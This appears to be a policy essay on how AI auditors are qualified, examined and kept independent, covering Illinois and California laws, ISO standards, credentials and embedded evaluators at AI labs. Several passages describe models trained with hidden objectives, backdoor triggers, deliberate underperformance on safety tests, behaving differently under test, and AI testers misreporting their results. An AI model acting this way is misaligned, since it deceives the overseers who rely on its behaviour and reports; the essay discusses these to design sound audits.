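Illinois requires a competent firm, AB 1405 a team whose members together have the necessary skills, and SB 813 sufficient expertise. None of them requires an examination or specifies what an individual auditor must know, but both California laws leave room for an examination. AB 1405 lets the agency adopt further professional standards, including standards of competence, and under SB 813 the agency could accept a certificate as evidence of technical expertise. Anyone designing an examination for AI auditors should therefore join the working groups that SB 813 requires the agency to convene, and do so well before the criteria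 are due.

### Whether California acted too early

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 from the start. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the Chamber's coalition argued that the bill was premature because comprehensive standards, qualified auditors and clear oversight did not yet exist, and that the resulting audits would be costly, inconsistent and perhaps ineffective. At a hearing covered by Citizen Portal, a Chamber witness said a registry without clear standards would "breed distrust".

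The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, answered at the same hearing that businesses could not operate without audited financial statements and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI systems. The comparison is limited because financial auditors check a company's books against detailed accounting rules. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, offers a better reply. The committee's staff noted that California legislators had repeatedly written independent audits into AI bills, including early versions of the state's frontier AI law and its companion chatbot law, but that none of these requirements had become law by July 2026. The staff thought the Chamber's own letter helped explain why. Legislators could not require audits while nobody had settled who could conduct them,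 and the two bills would begin to settle that question.

AB 1405 never required a company to get an audit, so the Chamber was wrong to describe it as a mandatory auditing regime. The Chamber was right that the bill lacked meaningful professional requirements. The enacted version has better independence rules, but an incompetent firm can still register. The register seems worth having, but being listed on it would be a poor reason to trust any particular auditor.

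Business groups had more success against SB 813. An earlier version would have created a seven-member commission to set safety standards, and the Chamber argued that no seven people could know enough about AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. The enacted law relies on the agency instead of a commission, with advice from working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

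The cost of registering is also a worry. The Government Operations Agency estimated that running the 2025 version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations, though the enacted version may cost more or less. The agency can charge annual fees up to the reasonable cost of administration. If fees covered the whole estimate and 100 firms registered, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. With 524 firms, the number DSIT counted in the UK, each would pay roughly $9,500 to $19,000. A large accountancy firm could easily pay either amount, but for a small nonprofit the higher fee would equal much of a tester's salary. Unless the legislature subsidises the register or the agency sets fees by firm size, the fees could push out the specialists that California most needs.

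### When the lead auditor declines to sign

A lead auditor in Illinois who finds that a developer skipped a test it had promised in its framework should usually still sign the audit report. Her signature certifies her findings and does not endorse the company, so she can sign a report that finds serious non-compliance. The developer must then publish a redacted copy within 30 days, whereas refusing to sign would keep the finding out of public view.

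It makes sense for the lead auditor to refuse to sign if she cannot certify any result, perhaps because the developer withheld records, or if her own firm has rewritten her conclusion. The developer still needs a signed report to comply with the Act. It can hire another firm, or her employer can appoint another lead auditor, and the Act has no rule for either case. The developer need not tell the state that the first auditor left, explain why, or show her findings to the next one. If she never delivers a report, the 30-day period for publication never begins, and her confidentiality agreement may stop her from telling the public. Her successor could then sign in good faith after seeing less evidence than she did.

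A developer that did this would still take some risk, because the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, and an employee might tell the Attorney General about the first audit. But the state would find out only by chance. In California, the company could go further and withhold a signed, critical report, because AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the client.

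Legislators could close much of the gap with a short amendment. It would require the developer to notify the Attorney General when an auditor leaves or declines to sign, give the auditor a chance to state her reasons, and give her successor access to her findings. Companies listed on American stock exchanges already have to disclose a change of financial auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one.

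The EU AI Act has a partial solution that relies on notified bodies, organisations that national authorities designate to check products against EU rules before sale. A notified body that refuses a certificate must inform the other notified bodies. A company applying for a certificate must also declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another body. The company can still try a second body after a refusal, but that body should know about the refusal.

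To become a notified body, an organisation must satisfy the authority that it is independent of the companies it assesses and of their competitors. It must avoid consultancy that could compromise its judgement, carry liability insurance, and have permanent access to staff who know the relevant kinds of AI. Unlike California's register, this system requires a substantive check before work begins, but the check is on the organisation and includes no common examination for its staff.

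Notified bodies will assess only some of the systems that the EU classes as high-risk. Companies that sell software for sorting job applicants or scoring borrowers, for example, will assess their own systems. Among stand-alone systems, only biometric ones may need a notified body, mainly where the company has not fully applied official standards. AI inside products such as medical devices goes through the outside checks that those products already need. Notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models, including the ones that Illinois auditors will examine.

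The EU's rules for designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but in 2026 the EU postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay in work gives prospective bodies more time to recruit but less income to pay for it.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

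The nearest deadline comes from a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" that the White House released on 29 September 2026 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering making the commitments binding.

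Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, objects that the accord does not specify who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The objection is a good one, even though Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would gain from the minimum qualifications Desai wants.

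Stan (2026) reported on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, that the six companies will hire external safety auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. On that timetable, some auditors may accept the work before they know which standards they will be checking. A careful auditor would first ask for the criteria in writing and for the right to report that the criteria are inadequate.

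Some members of Congress want stricter entry rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal centre would license independent verification organisations, set their qualifications and conflict rules, and suspend or revoke the licences of violators. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed organisation twice a year to judge whether their safety measures were adequate and whether they had complied with the law. This review would go well beyond the one in Illinois, where the auditor mainly checks compliance.

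In July, Trahan and a colleague introduced a bipartisan bill, which Trahan has since revised. By early December it was one of three major frontier AI proposals in Congress, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), and none had become law. Another, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

The Illinois Act lets a developer comply with a federal regime instead if the state finds that the federal requirements, including independent audits, are at least substantially equivalent. If Congress created a federal licence for auditors and Illinois accepted it, developers could use licensed auditors under the federal rules, and the Act's vague test of "demonstrated competence" would matter much less.

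## Setting competence standards, training and examinations

A certificate would help California's agency or a developer in Illinois judge an auditor only if it distinguished people who can find faults from those who can't.

Certifiers who want accreditation follow ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. It applies to any occupation, so it covers how to run a fair examination and leaves the content to whoever designs the scheme. The accreditation body IAS (2026) gives its certifiers until 27 March 2029 to move from the 2012 edition to the one published in March 2026. The main addition in the public draft (ISO, 2025) was a set of rules on using AI in certification, and the published edition also has such rules, according to BSI's *What is BS ISO/IEC 17024:2026*.

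### From job analysis to withdrawal

A certifier starts with a job analysis, which lists the tasks in the job and what a person must know and be able to do for each. The certifier uses the results to set the entry requirements, the examination and the time between renewals. Experts in the work must take part in the analysis, and no single interest group may dominate it. For AI assessors, the certifier might ask 40 or 50 working assessors which tasks they did over the past year, how often they did them, and how much harm a mistake could have caused. A task done once a year may deserve a large share of the exam marks if doing it badly would let a dangerous model pass assessment.

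The analysis will go badly if nobody has decided which job it is about. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on audits that look at how the parts of an AI system work together. More than half never specified an auditor's role, and the average document spread the auditing over three kinds of people, such as developers, outside experts and users. A certificate in "AI auditing" would have to test all of them on everything. A narrower job is easier to specify. For someone who tests frontier models before release, the analysis might produce this:

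| Task | What she must be able to do | How to examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on scope and access | Recognise which claims the agreed access cannot support | Written case |
| Test the model | Find a fault that nobody has described to her | Practical test on a model with a planted flaw |
| Check the surrounding software | Trace a bad outcome back to the part that caused it | Practical test on system logs |
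| Supervise AI that does the testing | Estimate what it missed | Practical test on an AI tester's report |
| Report, or decline to sign | State the limits of the evidence and hold to a finding under pressure | Oral test, with an examiner playing the client |

The last task is partly a skill, though scheme designers could easily leave it out because it looks more like character than knowledge. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes incomplete documentation and poor logging as common obstacles to AI audits. An examiner could test this skill by removing an important record from a case, so that the right answer is that the evidence supports no conclusion. Candidates who have only practised on complete files will tend to produce a conclusion anyway.

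The certifier has to keep training apart from examining. A company that sells both has a reason to pass its own students, since a course with a high failure rate is hard to sell. ISO's draft treats the combination as a threat to impartiality but does not ban it. The certifier may not insist on its own course when an equivalent exists, or imply that taking it makes certification easier. A trainer should not normally examine her own students, and whoever decides on the certificate must not have trained or examined the candidate. These rules are hard to apply in frontier AI, where the same few people may be the best available teachers and examiners. They could perhaps alternate, teaching one year's candidates and examining the next year's.

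The draft requires evidence that pass and fail decisions are valid and that different sittings of the exam are equally hard, but it sets no pass mark. Many certifiers set one with the Angoff method, in which each member of an expert panel estimates the chance that a barely competent candidate would answer each question correctly. If the panel's average estimates for three questions are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the candidate's expected score is 2.1 out of 3, so the pass mark is 70%. The panel should then try the exam on known experts and on beginners, because similar scores from both groups would show that the questions test the wrong things.

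Even a fairly good examination passes some of the wrong people. Suppose that 100 people sit it, that 60 of them are competent, and that it passes 90% of the competent candidates and 20% of the rest:

0.90 × 60 + 0.20 × 40 = 54 + 8 = 62.

So 62 people pass, including 8 (about one in eight) who should not have, and 6 competent people fail. A higher pass mark might let through 75% of the competent candidates and 5% of the others. Then 47 people would pass, only 2 of them wrongly, but 15 competent people would fail. That is a serious loss when the country may have only a few dozen candidates.

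The outcome also depends on who applies. If only 30 of the 100 candidates were competent, 27 competent and 14 incompetent candidates would pass at the original pass mark, so about a third of the 41 certificates would go to people who can't do the job. This could happen to a fashionable credential that attracts many applicants from other fields, even if the exam stayed the same.

Supervised experience can show some of what an examination misses. Under the draft, entry requirements must match the competences in the job analysis, so requiring "five years in IT" would be hard to defend for a tester of frontier models. A log of six assessments done under a certified lead, with the lead's comments on each, would be much better evidence. In the first few years there will be too few certified leads and audits for all candidates, since the Illinois audits begin only in 2028. Certifiers could count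 practice audits and evaluations done inside developers towards the total.

Certificates should also expire. Under the draft, the certifier decides how long a certificate lasts by considering, among other things, how fast the technology changes, how mature the field is and how much harm an incompetent holder could do. All three suggest a short period for frontier AI. The certifier must also consider methods for renewal that include a new examination, a structured interview and records of satisfactory work. A holder's own declaration that she has kept up with the field does not count as an impartial check.

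Between renewals, the certifier needs a procedure for suspending a certificate, and for withdrawing it or narrowing its scope if the holder does not fix the problem in time. The certifier must not outsource these decisions, and someone who had no part in the original decision must decide any appeal or approve its outcome. The draft makes a code of conduct optional, but AI assessors should have one, because without it the certifier may have no clear ground for acting against a skilled holder who knowingly signs a false report.

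### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of audit teams

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, covers the narrower job of auditing a company's AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001. Its requirements apply to the certification body that sends the auditors. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces many of them in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for bodies seeking accreditation.

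Every auditor on the team must be able to apply knowledge of AI, management systems, auditing principles, and how to monitor and evaluate an AI management system. The team may divide the technical knowledge of the client's activity among its members, so one can understand image recognition and another fraud detection. Together they must be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system responsible. The people who review the report and decide on the certificate must know the same subjects, which should make it harder for a manager who doesn't understand the audit to overrule it.

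The standard thus treats competence largely as something a team has, as most of the practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed would prefer. Its weakness is that each certification body sets its own criteria for auditors and decides how deep their knowledge must be, so two accredited bodies could require quite different levels of competence.

Other clauses require the body to have insurance or an equivalent in proportion to its clients' turnover, which could be expensive for a small firm with one very large client. A binding annex on audit time should make it harder for a firm to rush its auditors. The standard may soon matter more in Europe, where CEN released it for public comment from August to October as a draft European standard, *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026).

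UKAS was still piloting accreditation for AI management system certification in 2025, but has since granted it to BSI, as BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) reported in January. BSI can therefore certify companies with UKAS's backing, but the accreditation does not cover certifying individual auditors.

### Auditing a management system is different from testing a model

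An auditor of a management system checks, for example, whether staff carry out the reviews that company policy requires. Someone who tests a model for dangerous behaviour tries to make it misbehave and looks for signs that it is hiding something. A company could keep perfect records of a safety review and still release a dangerous model if the reviewers used a test that could not detect the danger. A model could also be safe even if the company's chaotic paperwork made that hard to prove.

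Testing a model is also different from testing the product built around it. Davis and colleagues give the example of software that introduces formatting errors into patients' records before they reach a diagnostic model. Tests of the model alone would never find these errors. Many of the documents they reviewed reported a model's accuracy as if it described the whole system. An examination for AI assessors should include a case that exposes this mistake.

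The management system auditor at least has a published standard to work from. Among the 58 documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 5% (so two at most) referred to an established standard or certification. Their searches ended in November 2024, covered a narrow part of the literature, and mostly found proposals for audits that nobody had yet carried out, so the figure is poor evidence of what commercial auditors do today. The documents also offered more than 28 approaches to assessing 33 different qualities, from robustness to trust, so the review is better evidence that examiners can't simply take a syllabus from published research.

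### What the existing credentials leave untested

ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security professionals, offers the Advanced in AI Audit credential (AAIA). Several certifiers offer certificates for lead auditors of ISO/IEC 42001 management systems. IEEE, an engineers' association, runs an AI ethics programme called CertifAIEd.

| Credential | Who may enter | Examination | Experience | What it leaves untested |
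|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAIA | Holders of certain audit or accounting credentials | Multiple choice, on AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques | Whatever the earlier credential required | Whether the holder can find an unknown fault in a model |
| ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor | Depends on the certifier | Auditing a management system against the standard; TRECCERT's is online, with remote invigilation | Depends on the certifier | Whether the company's models are dangerous |
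| IEEE CertifAIEd | People who have used AI at work | Follows a course on accountability, transparency, privacy and algorithmic bias | At least one year, not necessarily in auditing | Dangerous capabilities and deliberate deception by a model |

The AAIA's entry rule suits experienced auditors who want to move into AI. ISACA has widened it to accept more accounting qualifications, including those from Australia, Canada and Japan. But the rule still admits an accountant with a listed credential who has never tested a model, and excludes a researcher without one who has spent five years finding dangerous behaviour in models. The general engineering examination for the Texas licence kept good programmers away in much the same way.

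IEEE has the opposite problem, since almost any office worker who has used AI for a year can apply. Candidates must pay for a course as well as the examination. With self-study, this costs a non-member $1,448 ($649 + $799), and the certificate lasts three years. Requiring the course would be hard to reconcile with ISO/IEC 17024 when a candidate has already learned the material elsewhere. IEEE offers a separate certification for lead assessors, and its public registry of certified professionals has about 240 entries.

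Lead auditor certificates made the most progress in 2026, because accreditation bodies began to check the certifiers. On 1 June TRECCERT's *All Articles* announced that ANAB, a large American accreditation body, had accredited its ISO/IEC 42001 schemes for certifying people, and TRECCERT's full announcement includes a statement from ANAB confirming this. PECB (2026) says UKAS accredited it on 18 August, and UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026), issued on 3 November, lists PECB's lead auditor scheme. The British government's September 2025 finding that no AI assurance certification came from a UKAS-accredited organisation is therefore out of date.

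A buyer should read these accreditations narrowly. UKAS found that PECB runs its schemes competently, consistently and impartially, but did not test whether people who pass later find more problems than people who fail. Both accreditations are based on the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024, so they do not show that either certifier meets the new rules on using AI in examinations.

An accredited lead auditor certificate is a reasonable thing to ask for in an audit of a company's AI management system. In an Illinois audit, either that certificate or the AAIA would help show that an auditor can plan the work and handle evidence, but neither would show that she understands frontier model safety. To judge that, a developer would need to look at her previous work or a colleague's.

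### A common foundation with specialist endorsements

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that could fill this gap. All auditors would first qualify in the basics of AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They could then add endorsements in specialisms such as testing capabilities, alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended), information security or biosecurity. Firms could earn accreditation if they had enough credentialed staff and sound quality management, and governments could require accreditation when they buy AI. The paper also uses "accreditation" for individuals, where the usual word is "certification".

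People without a credential could still do limited work on an audit team, such as technical analysis. This may be the proposal's most useful feature, because it lets teams use excellent testers who don't want a credential and lets newcomers gain supervised experience. Brundage and colleagues particularly want to recruit academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills and could use the extra income.

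The paper leaves open how to examine any of this. Specialist endorsements would worsen the shortage of candidates, since 60 people spread evenly over six specialisms would leave only ten for each examination. Certifiers in different countries could pool their candidates. It is also unclear who would set the standard. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, whose colleagues would be among the first to qualify. These contributors know the work better than almost anyone, but a scheme built around their methods could shut out people who have found better ones.

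### Examining people on a model with a planted flaw

The most direct way to test whether someone can detect a hidden fault is to hide one and have her look for it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), though to study audits rather than to certify anyone. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, and they sometimes give high scores for bad reasons. The researchers taught a language model about a list of these errors and trained it to exploit some of them. It learned to give answers that a reward model would overrate even when the user would not want them, such as recipes with chocolate added where it didn't belong.

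Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included searching the data, analysing the model's internal workings and trying to provoke odd behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

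Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. Still, the result is a warning that examiners must give every candidate the same access if they want to compare them. A tester who passed with full access has not shown that she can find the same fault from outside, so the certificate should state the test conditions for anyone who relies on it.

A practical examination could give candidates ten versions of a small open model to audit. One might write insecure code whenever the user mentions a certain company, and another might underperform on purpose in safety tests. A few would have no planted flaw, so a candidate who always reports a problem would fail. For each version, candidates would say whether something is wrong, give their evidence and state what they could not check.

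Using more versions makes the examination much more accurate. Suppose a competent candidate gets each one right 80% of the time and an incompetent one 40% of the time. An examination with a single model would pass 80% of the competent candidates and 40% of the others. With ten models and a pass mark of seven, it would pass about 88% and 5%. If the same 100 people sat it, about 55 would pass, including 2 who should not have, compared with 8 out of 62 before. The calculation assumes that success on one model doesn't affect the chance of success on another. At half a day per model, the examination would take a full working week, which is demanding but not unreasonable for someone who will sign legally required audits.

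Keeping the examination secret would be a constant problem. ISO's draft requires certifiers to guard against the risks of reusing examination materials, and a flaw planted in a model no longer tests a candidate who has heard about it from a former one. The certifier would need a large stock of altered models and would have to keep replacing them.

A harder objection is that planted flaws may not resemble the ones that arise by accident. An examiner has to think of a flaw before planting it, and the worst real flaws may be ones nobody has thought of. Having several independent teams make the models would help a little. The only real check is whether people who did well in the examination later find more flaws in real systems, which requires regular inspection of working auditors.

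### How long a pass stays meaningful

Knowledge of frontier AI goes out of date quickly, though nobody has measured how quickly for assessors. If 30% of a tester's still-current knowledge became obsolete each year, only 34% of what she originally knew would be current after three years, when an IEEE certificate would come up for renewal. Audit findings can go out of date even faster. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it, and propose that findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold.

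Some knowledge, such as statistics, stays current for a long time, but this year's methods of attacking an AI agent may be out of date by next year. It would make sense for the foundation certificate to last two years and the specialist endorsements one, with a short practical test at each renewal. When an important new kind of system appears, the certifier could set an extra test before renewal. ISO's draft already requires certifiers to publish how they will check existing certificate holders when a change to the scheme calls for additional assessment.

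Frequent renewal examinations take time that assessors could spend testing models, and people with other options may let the certificate lapse. A certifier could reduce the burden by accepting a recent assessment, reviewed by an independent examiner, in place of the practical test. It should not accept conference attendance, which is easy to record but shows little about whether someone can still find a fault.

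### Supervising AI that does the testing

AI can now do much of the testing itself, and Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audit procedures wherever feasible. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (July 2025), Anthropic gave the planted-flaw exercise to an AI agent, which uncovered the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised the figure to 42%. Models have improved greatly since, so current ones would probably do better. The assessor's job will increasingly be to decide how far to trust the agents' results.

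She therefore also needs to use planted flaws to estimate how many flaws an AI tester has missed. Suppose she plants 20 flaws in a system and the AI tester finds 15 of them (75%), along with 30 that she did not plant. If the real flaws are about as hard to find as the planted ones, the system has roughly 30 / 0.75 = 40 real flaws, and the AI tester has missed about 10. If the real flaws are harder to find, it has missed more.

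She also has to know how to interpret a test run with no failures. If an AI tester runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a product that handles a million requests a day, that could mean up to 3,000 failures a day. Even this limit holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test. Running a million tests would not help if they all missed the same kinds of failure, which is a particular risk when the AI tester and the model under test come from the same developer.

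ISO's rules for certifiers that use AI would be a good starting point for assessors. The certifier must have experts validate the AI's results, keep the AI under human oversight and show that its use is valid, reliable and fair. An examiner could test candidates on these rules by giving them an AI tester's report and the logs behind it. The report might list 500 completed tests when the logs contain only 300, or describe a crash as a safe refusal. Candidates would fail if they accepted the report without checking the logs.

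Examiners will also have to decide when candidates may use AI. The draft requires certifiers to keep unauthorised aids out of the examination, which is difficult when candidates sit it at home. The sensible arrangement is a supervised part without AI, followed by a longer practical part in which candidates can use any AI tools they like. The supervised part checks that candidates can judge the work themselves, since an examination that always allowed AI might certify people who can't tell when it is wrong. The practical part is needed because candidates will never have to work without AI on the job.

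## Keeping assessors independent of the companies they assess

An assessor who can find a hidden fault must also be willing to report it. A developer that wants to punish an assessor it employs has to demote or dismiss her, and employment law may protect her. If she works for an outside firm, the developer can hire a different firm when the contract ends. It needn't give a reason, and companies change suppliers so often that she would struggle to prove retaliation. The developer doesn't even have to make a threat, because the firm's partners know which clients bring in the most money and can guess which findings would lose those clients.

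### What a refusal costs an audit firm

Suppose a client pays an auditor $100,000 a year and she expects the work to last another five years, for a total of $500,000. If she signs, the client has a 5% chance of dropping her now. If she refuses, the chance is 60%. Refusing therefore costs her

(0.60 − 0.05) × $500,000 = $275,000

in expected fees. This overstates her loss if she can quickly fill the time with other work, as a good tester often could while testers are scarce. It understates the loss if other developers hear that she is difficult, or if her firm sells the same client other services. With another $400,000 a year of consulting at stake, refusing would cost the firm $1,375,000.

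Now suppose that a public body assigns auditors and pays them from a central pool. The client can no longer drop the auditor, so her chance of losing the work is 5% whether she signs or refuses, and refusing costs her nothing. Developers would need some right to object to an auditor, for example over a conflict of interest, and some would abuse it. If objections raised her chance of losing the work to 8% when she refused, refusing would cost her $15,000.

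Central assignment also makes inspections more effective. Suppose an auditor who signs a false report loses $500,000 of work if an inspector finds out. If the client chooses the auditor, inspectors must catch more than 55% of false reports before the auditor does better financially by refusing to sign. Under central assignment, refusing costs the auditor only $15,000, so catching 3% is enough.

A firm with ten such clients could lose $5 million if one false report ruined its reputation, so a 5.5% chance of discovery would be enough to deter it even when clients choose their auditors. This usual argument that reputation keeps auditors honest is weak in frontier AI, where a firm may have only one or two large clients and a missed danger may stay hidden for years.

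### Who appoints and who pays

The client usually both chooses and pays the auditor, and the Illinois and California laws leave that arrangement in place while limiting auditors' other financial ties. A reform can change only one of these roles. Donors pay METR, for example, but Anthropic decides whether to give it access, so METR risks losing access but not a fee. A regulator could instead appoint the auditor and bill the developer, which might dispute the invoice but couldn't replace the auditor. Appointment probably matters more than payment, since the whole $275,000 in the example comes from the client's power to drop the auditor.

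Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Funding from insurers, donors or governments also has problems. An insurer has good reason to want the truth about losses it would cover, but less reason to care about a catastrophe far above the policy limit. Donors may lose interest or own shares in AI companies, and a government may want its national champion to release a model quickly. A levy on developers, fixed by law before the audit begins, seems the best option because a developer can't reduce it after a bad report.

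A public body that appoints auditors could come under pressure to choose lenient ones. Drawing names at random from a published list of qualified firms would make that harder. Somebody other than the developer should also set the scope of the audit, because even an independent auditor will miss a danger that she has no mandate to examine. CDT gives the example of New York City's law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow in scope to change what employers did.

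### The trial of environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence for changing how auditors get their work comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on this system with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, selected at random, went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

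For the other half, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Ordinary audits reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which faulty equipment is unlikely to explain. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied with the law. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and were more truthful under the new ones, so the change in incentives made a large difference even when the firm's skill stayed the same.

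The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which on a bell curve would move a typical plant from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for them.

The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. A government that adopted central payment without the repeat measurements might not get the same result.

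Repeat measurement is also the hardest part to copy for AI. A technician can put a probe in the same chimney a few weeks later, but a developer may have changed its model by then. Two competent teams may also disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Inspectors could still repeat tests with a clear numerical result, confirm that the auditor ran the tests she listed, and compare her conclusions with the logs. For this, the developer would have to keep a copy of the exact model and surrounding software she examined. The regulator must also see the results and be able to act on them. If an honest report goes only to the client, as California allows, the client has much less reason to fix the problem than a plant in Gujarat had.

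### Contract length, other work and later jobs

An auditor on a one-year contract could lose the client's fee every year. If the contract lasts five years and the client can't cancel it, her fee is safe until renewal. If the contract also can't be renewed, she has no later fee from that client to protect.

Mandatory rotation has a similar effect, but it protects her least at the start. Suppose the client in the example could still drop her but had to change auditors after five years. Refusing would then cost her $275,000 at the beginning and 0.55 × $200,000 = $110,000 with two years left. Rotation also brings in a new auditor with no reason to defend her predecessor's mistakes. The drawback is lost knowledge, which is a serious loss when an assessor needs months to learn a developer's internal systems.

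US law makes the lead partner on a listed company's financial audit step aside after five years but lets the firm stay. The new partner may notice things the old one missed, but the firm has just as much money to lose by refusing to sign off. EU law generally requires a change of firm, usually after ten years. For frontier AI, a reasonable compromise would be to appoint each assessor for about three years, with no immediate renewal, and to bar the developer from ending the term early without cause.

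Bans on consulting deal with the larger sums. In 2000 the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many such services to the listed companies they audit. A ban for AI auditors should cover business in both directions, since an assessor like Accenture can be a developer's customer as well as its supplier.

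An assessor who hopes to work for the developer next year also has a reason to go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and auditing in either direction, and OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors include them. A long ban could drive good testers out of auditing, so six to twelve months, perhaps with some pay, is probably the practical limit. Rules for individuals also don't cover a developer that wants to buy the assessor's company. According to press reports that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, now one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

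### Access and publication at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside assessors often used to see only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do damage inside the company long before the public gets it. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't reveal. Apollo Research had an interest in the conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound.

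Deeper access can make assessors less independent, because an assessor who needs the company's laptops, desks and staff to do her work has more to lose if the company withdraws them.

Anthropic's terms for METR have improved quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the company's August report. Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact anything in it, though it made no redactions. Under the arrangement announced in October, Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). It can still redact non-public information, but METR may say whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. Anthropic said that the redactions in METR's November report were meant to withhold confidential information that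 could speed up other developers, and that some were hard to describe without revealing that information.

OpenAI's four assessors started later and have narrower access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests. Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a month, and Apollo Research can't establish this independently, OpenAI can keep the remark out of the report by declining to confirm it, although Apollo Research may say that OpenAI declined.

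| Assessor | Scope | What the company can hold back | What the assessor can say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with employee-like access | Non-public information; no veto | That redactions occurred and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert control, over four months | Confidential information; unconfirmed remarks by employees | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions |
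| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; probably a test of its monitors | Confidential information | Depends on the terms for each assessment |
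| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training, by studying models' inner workings | Confidential information | It will publish some findings, but mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI may also ask its assessors to delay publication. A short delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use before the company fixes it. An open-ended delay could keep a finding from the public until after the release it concerns. A good contract would set a limit, perhaps 30 days, and let a neutral person settle disputes over redactions. Transluce can go to the OpenAI Foundation's board committee, which is better than appealing to the managers it is assessing but still not neutral.

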